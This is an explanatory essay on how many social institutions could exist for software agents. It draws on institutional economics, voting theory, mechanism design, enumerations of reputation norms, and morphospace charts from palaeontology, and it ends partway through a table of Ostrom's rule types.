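# How large is the space of possible social institutions for artificial agents?

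## Institutions, artificial agents and the question

A social institution is a system of rules, positions and expectations that organises how agents deal with one another. Markets, courts, firms and states are institutions, and so is a norm of reputation among traders without written contracts. Economists, sociologists and lawyers developed their theories of institutions only for humans. Software agents now search the web, write programs and buy things, and they differ from people in ways those scholars did not have to consider. It is an open question how many kinds of institution such agents could have and whether most would resemble human ones.

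Suppose a software agent agrees to audit a company's accounts by Friday for $100. On Wednesday its operator makes an exact copy of it. Both agents now have a record of accepting the job, and both can do it. Who owes the audit, and who gets the $100? Perhaps the copy is not a party to the contract and owes nothing. Perhaps each agent owes an audit, and the company gets two audits and two bills. Or perhaps they share one duty, and whichever finishes first is paid. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) presents working programs for three ways of treating such a copy: as a new supplier, as a licensed tool, or as an heir to some of the original's commitments. There has been little reason to settle this in human contract law, because people cannot be copied.

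### What counts as an institution

Scholars disagree about what an institution is, and the custom of driving on the right is enough to separate the three main accounts.

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These include formal rules such as laws, informal ones such as conventions, and the way people enforce both. North saw institutions as the rules of the game, and firms and political parties as the players. In the case of driving, he would count both the rule to keep right and the fine for breaking it as part of the institution.

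The definition mentions humans twice, which is easy to fix. Rules that people don't follow are a harder problem for it. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2014) mentions a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers and was still law in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it. The paper also describes North American highways with a limit of 65 miles per hour where many people drive at up to 75 because, on the explanation it sketches, the police mostly ignore small excesses. It is unclear whether the institution in that case is a limit of 65 or of 75.

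The economist Leonid Hurwicz made the idea of a rule more exact with the game form, which economists also call a mechanism. A game form consists of the moves open to each participant and an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of moves. Adding the participants' preferences over those results turns the game form into a game. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, separated game forms from preferences because legislators can change moves and results directly but cannot legislate what people want. On the road, the moves are keeping left and keeping right. The outcome function assigns a safe passing to two drivers who each keep right, and a collision or a fine to a driver on the wrong side. Earlier, Hurwicz (1996), in *Institutions as Families of Game Forms*, had identified an institution with a whole family of game forms, because a single law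 can allow many of them. For example, a statute might fix the side of the road but leave the size of the fine to the courts. Powers, in *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*, follows Hurwicz in also counting the political process that produces the rules, which here would be the legislature's procedure for choosing a side.

The third account starts from behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. If everyone else keeps right, a driver who moves to the left crashes, so keeping right is an equilibrium. Keeping left is another. The economist Andrew Schotter wrote in 1981 that institutions are properties of a game's equilibria and not of its description (quoted in Carmona (2002), *On the Notion of Social Institutions*). On his view, the institution on the road would be the regularity that drivers keep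 right because they expect other drivers to. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, give an example that distinguishes this account from North's. A legislature could enact a rule that women drive on the right and men on the left. The rule would be clear and technically feasible, but nobody would have a reason to obey it.

The number of possible institutions depends heavily on the account of institutions. When each of twenty drivers has a fixed side of the road, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible rules. If any driver may meet any other, and all of them want only to avoid a crash, exactly two of those rules are equilibria. A theorist who counts rules would therefore find about half a million times as many possible institutions as one who counts equilibria, even if they agreed on every fact about the road.

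Both views leave some things unexplained. Shepsle, who used the game-form view in his early work, writes in *The Rules of the Game* (2016) that it does not explain where rules come from, how long they last or why anyone complies. He points out that a majority of the United States Senate can depart from the Senate's standing rules when it wants to. The equilibrium account explains more about compliance, but Powers objects that it explains change badly. In its models, a society moves from one equilibrium to another by chance drift and then by competition between whole groups, whereas the farmers who shared irrigation water in southern Spain adjusted their rules by trial and error over about a thousand years.

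### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Some equilibria don't fit anyone's idea of an institution. The best-known example comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game. Suppose two agents agree to exchange services, and each can either cooperate by doing the work properly or defect by delivering junk. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose moves label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
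|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. (Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average 2.5.) Hindriks and Guala argue that mutual defection is not an institution, because each player can choose to defect without considering the other. They define an institution as a rule in equilibrium, which means that the players base their moves on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and none has a reason to break the rule while the others follow it.

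Suppose a court changes the payoffs in the table by fining every defector 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 2 points, compared with 3 for cooperating, and defecting against another defector brings −2, compared with 0, so cooperation is better whatever the other player does. Any fine above 2 points has the same effect and passes Hurwicz's strong test of successful enforcement, which requires some legal move to beat every illegal one. But someone has to run the court, and the judge may prefer a bribe. Hurwicz therefore denied that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. A player who cannot gain from any other legal move may still gain a lot from an illegal one, and the game people actually play, which he called the true game, includes both kinds of move.

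Many sociologists would consider a single traffic rule too small to be an institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* treats conventions as what institutions are made of, and cites the sociologist Jonathan Turner, who defines an institution as a complex of positions, roles, norms and values. Road traffic has these too, with its licensed drivers, examiners, police and magistrates. Defining an institution by its rules, positions and expectations draws on both views. This definition does not require the system to be an equilibrium. Carmona also omits that requirement, so that one can describe an institution before asking whether it would last.

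### Artificial agents and their capacities

An artificial agent is a software system that pursues goals by acting. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that agents perceive their surroundings, make decisions and learn from experience. Most agents in 2026 are built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store and the controls of a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

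An agent's model, memory files, instructions and passwords can be separated and may be stored on different machines, while a person's skill, memory, body and legal name stay together. Agents' capacities are the things they can and cannot do that matter for institutions, and seven of these capacities distinguish software agents from people.

- Copying: an operator can run the same saved agent on two servers at once, and both copies then carry the same identifier, as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out.
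- Division: one agent can branch into two that go separate ways. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, the branch inherits its source's record up to that point, with permissions no wider than the source's.
- Merging: branches can pool their work. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe agents that give subtasks to their own copies and recombine the results, which still falls short of two agents becoming one.
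- Rollback: an operator can return an agent or its surroundings to an earlier state. *Planarian* (2026) restores files, running processes and remote services while the agent keeps its memory of failed attempts. A rewind in *L3M* cannot call back a web request that has already gone out.
- Short life: an agent may exist only for the length of one small job, as Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe.
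- Inspectable code: anyone who holds the files can read the program and the billions of numbers inside the model, though hardly anyone, Arbel and colleagues add, knows what the numbers mean.
- Memory separable from identity: an operator can carry an agent's name and memories over to a different model on a different server, or keep the name and change what lies behind it.

For now, several of these are mostly things an operator does to an agent. That may change, since the agents Evans and colleagues describe start copies of themselves.

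An agent's capacities affect both parts of Hurwicz's game form, which are the moves available and the outcomes that follow from them. Copying oneself is a move that no human contract had to list. A saved backup changes the outcome of a move, and so changes the force of a penalty. One of Hurwicz's examples of enforcement without guards comes from tribes in what is now Washington state, who left a wrongdoer without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore. This works because a person has only one body, but an artificial agent whose operator kept a copy on the mainland could resume work the same day.

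### Two answers

One answer is that human institutions are a small sample of the possible ones. With a human auditor, the same person does the work, signs it, answers for the errors and collects the fee. If the auditor can be copied, the duty, the liability and the fee could each fall to the original, the copy or both jointly. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements instead of one, and merging copies or rolling them back to an earlier state would add more. People would not have tried these arrangements, because nobody needed them. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that scientists should study societies of AI agents in their own right, and not only as simulations of human society.

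Most of the 27 look useless, and the rival answer starts from this. It holds that institutions solve problems that human beings did not invent. Agents want more than there is, their aims conflict, and they have reason to break a promise whenever they would gain by it. North kept scarcity, and the competition that follows from it, as a basic assumption of his economic history, and neither depends on having a human body. Computer time, for example, can still be scarce for artificial agents, because copying an agent does not copy the computer time it runs on.

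In Hindriks and Guala's model of property, two parties want the same plot of land. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both keep off, each gets 1. A rule that whoever arrived first may use the land ends the fighting, and parties who are equally likely to arrive first average 1.5 each. The argument does not depend on what the parties are made of. Evans and colleagues argue similarly that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. They expect large populations of AI agents to need digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies.

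The property rule assumes that the parties can tell who came first. If the first arrival has since split into two copies, both have an equally good claim. A defender of the narrow answer can reply that agents would adopt a further rule for copies, probably one resembling inheritance or partnership. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the amended rule still counts as a familiar institution.

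Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of this dispute. Game theorists can prove whether an arrangement is an equilibrium for agents with stated capacities, but this leaves open whether real agents would ever reach it. Economists argue that if competition weeds out inefficient rules, only a few of the many possible institutions may survive. Greif and Kingston point out, however, that powerful groups often block changes that would benefit everyone else. Biologists and historians can come closest to rerunning history by comparing separate lineages or societies that faced the same problem to see whether they solved it the same way. Any inference from the human record must also take into account that the whole sample comes from one species.

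Researchers have begun to observe AI agents directly, both in laboratories and on Moltbook, a social network for them. But the language models behind these agents learned from human writing, and engineers have long deliberately borrowed human designs. For example, *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) specifies institutions for software agents, starting from North's rules of the game and using a Spanish fish market as its main example. A market among today's agents is therefore weak evidence that agents without this human influence would have set one up.

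## What it means for the space to be large

How wide the range of possible institutions is depends on what one counts as possible. Suppose the company wants a payment rule for cases like the earlier one, in which an agent accepted a $100 audit and then acquired an exact copy. Its first draft has two clauses: every agent that delivers a sound audit gets $100, and the company never pays more than $100 for one audit. If both agents deliver, the company cannot follow both clauses. A second draft gives the whole fee to the original. This rule is consistent, but the two agents may hold the same records under the same identifier, in which case neither they nor the company can tell which is the original. The company could instead pay $100 to every copy that delivers. Agents could easily follow that rule, but one that wanted money would make a thousand copies of itself, and the company would stop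 ordering audits.

The drafts fail at different stages. An institution is coherent if agents could follow all its rules without contradiction. The first draft is not coherent. An institution is implementable if agents with given capacities can run it. An implementable institution is viable if it also passes a stated test once agents act in it, such as lasting a century or resisting cheats. The institution space is the set of all coherent institutions, given a stated way of telling them apart.

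The size of the space depends on whether we count coherent, implementable or viable institutions. There are infinitely many coherent ones simply because a fine can be $1, $1.01 or any other amount, so a count based on coherence alone teaches us little. Which institutions are implementable depends on the agents. For example, a serial number that no one could forge would make it possible to pay only the original agent and not its copies. Which institutions are viable depends on both the agents and the test for viability, since paying every copy might work for a week but ruin the company within a year.

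Some of the disagreement about how large the space is comes from confusing coherent arrangements with viable ones. If one person lists 27 ways to divide duty, liability and fee between an auditor and its copy, and another replies that most of them are useless, both may be right, because the first is counting coherent arrangements and the second is judging which are viable.

### Telling one institution from another

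Counting institutions also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. A seller can auction a painting by calling out rising prices until one bidder is left, or by collecting sealed bids and selling to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If each bidder knows what the painting is worth to them and bids sensibly, the same person wins at about the same price either way. These auctions are two institutions if we compare their rules, but one if we compare their outcomes. If we compare only their function, which is to settle who gets a scarce thing, they are also the same institution as a lottery or a waiting list.

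Counting institutions by function gives the smallest number, and function is also the vaguest basis for counting. If the function is "keeping order", every court, police force and feud counts as one institution, so the answer depends on which functions a theorist names and on the coordinates they use to compare institutions. Evans and colleagues compare by function when they expect AI agents to need equivalents of courtrooms. They would presumably still count a tribunal as a courtroom if it heard a case in four milliseconds with copies of one model as judge and jury, whereas someone who compares institutions by their rules would call it new.

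### A count of voting rules

In a small case, we can count every possible voting rule. Suppose two voters each rank three options without ties. There are 3! = 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of ballots. A voting rule assigns one of the six rankings to each pair as the group's ranking, so there are 6^36 possible rules, or about 10^28.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that none of them meets a short list of mild-looking conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* states as follows.

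- Unrestricted domain: the rule has to work whatever the voters' rankings are.
- Unanimity, or weak Pareto: if every voter prefers a to b, the group ranks a above b.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks a against b depends only on how each voter ranks a against b, and not on where they put c.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

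Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems*, had a computer generate every rule for two voters and three options that satisfies unanimity and independence. The program took less than a second and found two. Each makes a different voter the dictator, so non-dictatorship eliminates both. Tang and Lin then proved that if a rule satisfying all three conditions existed for more voters or more options, one would also exist for this small case, so there is none for larger elections either.

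A reader can follow most of the collapse by hand. Under independence, the group decides each pair of options separately. The two voters' opinions on a pair can combine in four ways, and the group needs a winner for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 procedures per pair and 16^3 = 4,096 for all three pairs. Unanimity settles the two combinations in which the voters agree, which leaves 2^2 = 4 procedures per pair, or 4^3 = 64 in total.

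Of these 64, all but the two dictatorships produce a cycle for some ballots. Suppose, for example, that the group settles every disagreement in favour of the option that comes first in the alphabet. One voter ranks the options b, c, a and the other ranks them c, a, b. They disagree about a and b, so the group puts a above b. They also disagree about b and c, so the group puts b above c. But both voters prefer c to a, so the group puts c above a, which completes a cycle and means the result is not a ranking.

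Relaxing a condition readmits some rules, but the number varies widely with the condition. Without independence, 6^18 rules (about 10^14) satisfy unanimity. One is the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, and breaks ties in some fixed way. If the group's preferences may be cyclic, all 64 pair-by-pair procedures are allowed again. Dropping unanimity adds rules of little interest, such as a fixed ranking that ignores the voters.

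Another way around Arrow's theorem is to restrict which rankings voters can have. Suppose the options lie on a line from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that with such "single-peaked" preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting on each pair never produces a cycle. The standard example of a cycle has three voters with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes all three rankings single-peaked. With three options, single-peaked voters never rank the middle one last, and here each option comes last for someone. Developers can't choose the preferences of a human electorate, but they influence what their agents want, so they might be able to guarantee single-peaked preferences and then use voting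 rules that Arrow's theorem excludes in general.

Arrow's conditions assume that all voters report their true rankings. A rule that looks good on that assumption may fail once people vote strategically.

### When many mechanisms become one

A result about strategic behaviour greatly reduces the number of mechanisms economists need to study. Suppose two bidders want a painting. Each knows how much they value it but not how much the other does, and each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If both care only about their expected gain, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half their value, so someone who values the painting at $80 bids $40.

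Now the auctioneer asks the bidders to report their values instead, and promises to halve each report and enter it as a bid. Someone with a value of $80 who reports $60 is bidding $30 in the old auction. That cannot do better than reporting $80, which enters the equilibrium bid of $40. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new auction, and the same person wins at the same price.

The same argument works for any equilibrium of any mechanism. A mediator asks the participants for their private information, works out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and does it for them. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could have gained in the original mechanism by acting as if they had different information, and nobody can gain that way in an equilibrium. So for every equilibrium of every mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which participants only report what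 they know, where honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcomes. This is the revelation principle. Allan Gibbard proved a version of it in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others generalised it later in the decade.

If only outcomes matter, many different auctions, ballots and haggling procedures reduce to one direct mechanism for each pattern of outcomes. The reduction applies to one equilibrium at a time, and the direct mechanism may have other equilibria in which people lie.

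The principle also assumes that whoever runs the direct mechanism is committed to its rules. The auctioneer learns that the winner would have paid up to $80 and still has to charge $40. If the auctioneer is a program, the bidders may be able to check its code in advance, which makes its commitment more credible than a person's. But the program's operator could read the reports, roll the program back to its state before the auction, and run it again with a minimum price of $79. Bidders who expect this will not report honestly, and they may do better with a clumsier mechanism that reveals less about them.

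The principle also assumes that participants can report everything relevant without effort or risk. In the painting example, each participant reports a single number. But an agent that negotiates for a firm may have private information spread over millions of words of memory and billions of model parameters that nobody can summarise, and handing it all over would let a rival run the same agent. The principle also assumes a fixed list of participants, but an agent that can copy itself might report several times under different names.

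When these assumptions fail, some mechanisms that an economist could treat as equivalent produce different outcomes. Artificial agents could therefore have more distinct institutions than people do, even if we count institutions as distinct only when their outcomes differ.

### All 4,096 reputation norms

Research on reputation counts rules, which the revelation principle doesn't do, and accounts for strategic behaviour, which Arrow didn't. People often help strangers who can never repay them, and one explanation is that others will hear about it and treat the helper better. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

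In the usual model, two members of a very large population meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can help, which lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount b, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. Every member has a public label, good or bad. After each meeting, the whole population updates the donor's label in the same way.

A reputation norm has two parts. Its action rule fixes whether a donor should help, given the donor's label and the recipient's label. There are four combinations of labels and two choices for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 action rules. Its assessment rule fixes the donor's new label, given both old labels and what the donor did. That makes eight combinations and 2^8 = 256 assessment rules. Together there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 norms.

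In 2004, the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched this whole set for norms under which nearly everyone helps as long as mistakes are rare, and under which a few newcomers with any other action rule do worse than the rest. Eight norms met both criteria, and researchers call them the leading eight. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) derives them algebraically, but the steps can also be explained in words.

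First, nearly everyone must have the same label. If good and bad members were both common, full cooperation would require donors to help regardless of either party's label, so a member who never helped would receive as much help as members who gave it. The labels are only names, so we can call the common one good. Good donors must then help good recipients and stay good when they do. They must refuse bad recipients, because otherwise a bad label would have no consequences. A good donor who refuses a good recipient must become bad.

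Mistakes will still make some members bad, and bad labels have to disappear faster than they spread. A bad member can recover when it is their turn to be the donor, but until then the good donors they meet refuse to help them. If refusing made those donors bad, each bad label would on average create another before it disappeared. So a good donor who refuses a bad recipient has to stay good, and a bad donor who follows the norm towards a good recipient has to become good. If the norm tells the bad donor to help, one who refuses has to stay bad, because otherwise bad donors would have no reason to help in order to recover.

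This settles three of the four entries in the action rule and five of the eight in the assessment rule. The other three assessments can go either way, which gives 2^3 = 8 norms. One is the assessment of a good donor who helps a bad recipient. That donor loses c and gains nothing, since refusing would have kept the good label. The other two cover meetings between two bad members, which are so rare that they hardly affect anyone's plans. The assessments determine the last action entry, because a bad donor helps a bad recipient only if helping leads to a good label and refusing leads to a bad one.

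| Norm | Label after a good donor helps a bad recipient | Label after a bad donor helps a bad recipient | Label after a bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor does to a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
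| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7 (Staying) | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) summarises what the eight have in common as four principles. Good members help each other and stay good (maintenance of cooperation). Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad (identification of defectors). Good donors may refuse to help bad recipients without becoming bad (justified punishment). Bad members can become good again by helping a good recipient (apology and forgiveness).

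The simplest reputation norm, image scoring, has no justified punishment, because helping always makes a donor good and refusing always makes a donor bad, whatever the recipient's reputation. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) describe how cooperation breaks down after one accidental refusal. The next donor refuses the offender and becomes bad for doing so, then another donor refuses that one, and so on.

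Even here the count depends on how one tells norms apart. Swapping the words "good" and "bad" throughout a norm changes how it is written but not the behaviour it produces. Counting such mirror images separately gives 4,096 norms, of which sixteen pass, while counting them as one gives 2,080, of which eight pass. The usual phrase, "eight out of 4,096", combines the eight from the second count with the 4,096 from the first.

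If we count norms by their outcomes, the leading eight are almost one norm, because under each of them nearly everyone is judged good and nearly everyone helps. Their outcomes diverge when information is poor. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) simulated networks in which agents could learn about a stranger only from the stranger's neighbours. The norms fell into three groups. The strictest, L7 and L8, worked best when few neighbours had seen anything, and L3 to L6 needed the most accurate information.

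### What changes with the assumptions

The count of eight includes only norms that are stable whenever b is larger than c, which is a demanding test. Murase and Hilbe found sixteen more norms that are stable if b is more than twice c. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and becomes good anyway. This makes a bad label less of a threat, because someone who has one loses b as a recipient but saves c as a donor. For the norm to be stable, the net loss of b − c must be larger than the c that a donor saves by refusing to help, which gives b > 2c.

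**Errors.** Glynatsi and colleagues worked out exact conditions for any rate of error. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a good label is worth exactly b, because a member is a recipient once, on average, between one turn as donor and the next. Without errors it therefore pays to help if b > c. Suppose that observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, that donors who mean to help fail with probability μₑ, and that a refusal passes for help with probability ε. The condition becomes

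b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

The benefit has to be about 1.04 times the cost when all three error rates are 1%, and about 1.54 times the cost when they are 10%. As μ approaches one half, the labels become random and no benefit is large enough.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on who is good, which Glynatsi and colleagues call a strong idealisation. If members judge by what they saw themselves, one may see a refusal to cooperate as justified punishment while another sees it as unprovoked. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki cite an earlier proof that Simple Standing can remain stable when opinions are private and Stern Judging cannot, although the two have identical stability conditions when opinions are public. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, note that populations can split into factions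 that hardly cooperate with each other. Artificial agents might avoid this problem by reading all labels from one shared database, provided they trust whoever maintains it.

*Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, by Schmid and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that grading reputations on a finer scale makes populations that follow one of four norms more likely to recover from a disagreement, and quicker to do so. A scale can also be too fine, so an intermediate one works best.

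**Probabilistic norms.** Observers might also forgive an offence only some of the time. Since a probability can be any number from 0 to 1, there are uncountably many such norms, so no computer could list them. Glynatsi and colleagues instead describe the stable ones with inequalities. Under some of these norms, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and the donor's own label doesn't matter. For such a norm to be stable when errors are negligible, helping a good recipient must raise the donor's chance of a good label by more than c/b compared with refusing, and helping a bad recipient must raise it by less than c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is one fifth, so a community could forgive almost 80% of unjustified refusals and remain stable.

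These inequalities restrict only the differences between probabilities, so stable norms can support almost any level of cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that a handful of categories will not cover these norms. If the difference is exactly c/b in every situation, helping and refusing give the same payoff. The norm is then a Nash equilibrium, but newcomers who behave differently do equally well and may spread by chance. Whether such a norm is viable depends on the test, and some tests exclude very little, as the folk theorems about repeated games show.

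**Costly punishment.** Suppose donors have a third option, which is to give up α to make the recipient lose β. There are now 3^4 = 81 action rules and 2^12 = 4,096 assessment rules, or 331,776 norms. Glynatsi and colleagues sorted the stable cooperative ones into six classes. In some, good donors punish bad recipients instead of merely refusing them, and cooperation survives with a smaller benefit. In two classes, a bad donor who meets a good recipient becomes good by giving up α to harm them. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret this as an apology. It works because the offender bears a loss, and within limits a larger α makes cooperation easier to sustain. This rule would be hard to think of by studying human customs, which is a small point in favour of the wide answer. However, the model leaves out any resentment the victim might feel.

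### More norms and smaller shares

Several research groups have enlarged the model by letting agents keep track of more information. The table treats a norm and its mirror image as one norm. Its last two columns give the norms that keep cooperation high and stable even when the benefit of cooperating is small.

| What agents keep track of | Possible norms | Viable norms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
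| What the donor did | 8 | 0 | none |
| The same, and the recipient's label | 36 | 2 | 1 in 18 |
| The same, and the donor's own label | 2,080 | 8 | 1 in 260 |
| Both labels, in groups of three | 131,328 | 128 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Both labels, when the recipient's label can change too | 524,800 | 256 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Both labels, with three grades of reputation | 33,061,685,760 | 2,067,861 | about 1 in 16,000 |

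In the first two rows, donors act on the recipient's label alone. These rows also illustrate the difference between implementable and coherent norms. Agents that keep no record of a donor's earlier label can run only 36 of the 2,080 norms, and two of those, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, are viable. Agents that see only whether someone helped can run eight, none of which is viable.

The figures for groups come from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*. Three players can each contribute to a pot, which grows by some factor before all three share it equally. When the pot grows by 10%, five of the twelve assessments in a norm's assessment rule must take particular values for the norm to be stable. The other seven are free, which gives 2^7 = 128 stable norms. Under all of them, a player contributes if both other players are good, and a good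 player holds back if either of the others is bad. The number of stable norms rises to 656 if the pot doubles and falls to 24 if it grows by only 2%. Murase and Hilbe's figure for changing recipients' labels is similarly sensitive, rising from 256 to 2,944 if the benefit is more than three times the cost.

*Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (Murase, Kim and Baek, 2021) used a supercomputer to examine all 33 billion norms possible with three grades of reputation. About two million were stable at every benefit-to-cost ratio it tried, from 1.1 to 10.

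As agents keep track of more, the number of viable norms tends to rise while their share of all norms falls. The two million viable norms could therefore be cited as evidence of a wide range, or their share, one in 16,000, as evidence of a narrow one. Murase and colleagues give a third figure by sorting their two million norms by function into 12 types. The types differ in how common the middle grade is, whether those who punish keep their full standing, and whether offenders recover at once or in steps. All the norms have some way to punish defectors and to recover from a mistake.

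Much of the variety also makes little practical difference. The free entries that separate the leading eight concern situations that hardly ever arise, and Wei and colleagues give the same reason why norms can differ in how they judge encounters with several bad players. If everyone in a community is good, it matters little what its norm prescribes when two bad players meet.

### How far an enumeration reaches

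Checking every rule in a model can show that no others pass a test, which a collection of examples cannot do. Murase and Hilbe proved that only the leading eight and the sixteen norms they added pass in the basic model, however large the benefit. A vast set of rules can therefore contain a small, orderly set of viable ones. But the result holds for random meetings, two labels, public opinions and a fixed list of moves. It doesn't apply to courts or contracts, which the model cannot represent. For most institutions, the full list of possible rules would be far too long to check, so researchers can only search parts of it.

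A stable norm may also be hard to reach. *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017) simulates a population in which 16 assessment rules compete, then repeats the simulation with one rule removed. Cooperation failed to evolve without image scoring, or without a harsh rule under which observers approve only of helping a good recipient. Neither rule belongs to the leading eight, and both were in the minority once cooperation was established. A list of stable norms would therefore omit two rules that the population needed for cooperation to evolve.

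More encouragingly, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports that simulated agents that learn from experience can sustain all eight norms if reputations are always visible and the weight the agents place on future rewards exceeds c/b. For groups, however, Wei and colleagues found that 12 of their 128 norms have a tipping point, and a population that starts below it slides into a lasting state where almost everyone is bad.

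They also asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge players in the three-person game. Both approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals, much as in image scoring. When the researchers explained that refusing can sometimes be justified, the language models became more willing to approve of it if both other players were bad. They seldom approved of it if only one was bad, although all 128 norms require approval in that case. The model of the game implies that a population of agents that judged this way would be vulnerable to free riders, even though 128 better norms were available.

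## Describing institutions by their coordinates

Researchers cannot list every possible rule for courts, markets or firms, but they can choose the features on which institutions differ and treat each as a coordinate, like latitude and longitude for places. A list of such coordinates is called a chart. Any combination of values describes a conceivable institution, so researchers can see which combinations match known institutions and which do not.

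### Raup's shells

The best-known chart of this kind is the palaeontologist David Raup's chart of coiled shells, from the 1960s. Raup described a shell as a tube wound around an axis, with its general form fixed by four numbers: the shape of the tube's opening, how fast the tube widens, how far the opening is from the axis, and how far it moves along the axis (*Extinction and morphospace occupation*). He entered combinations of these numbers into an analogue computer and viewed the resulting shells on an oscilloscope (Tamborini, 2026, *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form*). The four numbers leave out ornament, thickness and internal structure, so two shells at the same point on the chart can still look different.

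Raup also plotted the ammonoids, an extinct group related to squid, and found that most of the chart was empty. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, discuss one edge of the occupied region, where successive turns of the shell stop touching. Let W be the factor by which the shell's radius grows with each full turn, and let D be the distance from the axis to the inner edge of the latest turn, divided by the distance to its outer edge. The previous turn ends at 1/W of the present radius, so there is a gap between the turns if D is greater than 1/W. With W = 2 and D = 0.6, for example, the previous turn ends at 50% of the radius and the latest one starts at 60%. Shells with such gaps are weaker and less streamlined, and few ammonoids had them.

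An empty region may contain forms that are impossible, forms that are possible but unfit, or forms that by chance never evolved. Loose coils are possible, since the ammonoids' probable ancestors and some late ammonoids had them. Lack of time to spread also seems an unlikely explanation, because Tendler and colleagues show that after mass extinctions the survivors' descendants filled much the same triangle on a plot of W against D. This suggests that other shells were less fit, although the similar bodies the survivors had inherited may also have limited what they could grow.

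Gaps among institutions have similar explanations. A missing institution may be incoherent or not viable, nobody may have had a reason to try it, or the available agents may be unable to run it. Tamborini describes a parallel in architecture, where Achim Menges separated all the geometrically possible forms from those that a given set of robots and tools could make. Better robots would enlarge the second set but not the first. Similarly, agents with new capacities can run more institutions without changing which ones are coherent.

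### Seven types of rule

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) asks whether markets, families, sports and legislatures are made from the same building blocks, and sorts their rules into seven types. Each type corresponds to one part of a game, such as the players' moves or their payoffs. In *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change*, Ostrom and Basurto (2011) give examples from irrigation and describe what happens by default when a community has no rule of a given type.

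| Type of rule | What it settles | Example from an irrigation canal | Without any such rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | which roles exist | farmers take turns as monitor | there are no formal roles |
| Boundary | who can enter or leave a role | only local landowners may draw water | anyone can enter |
| Choice | what people in a role must, may or must not do | farmers draw water in a fixed order | people can do anything physically possible |
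| Aggregation | whose decisions count and how they combine | two neighbours must both agree to a change of turn | everyone acts independently |
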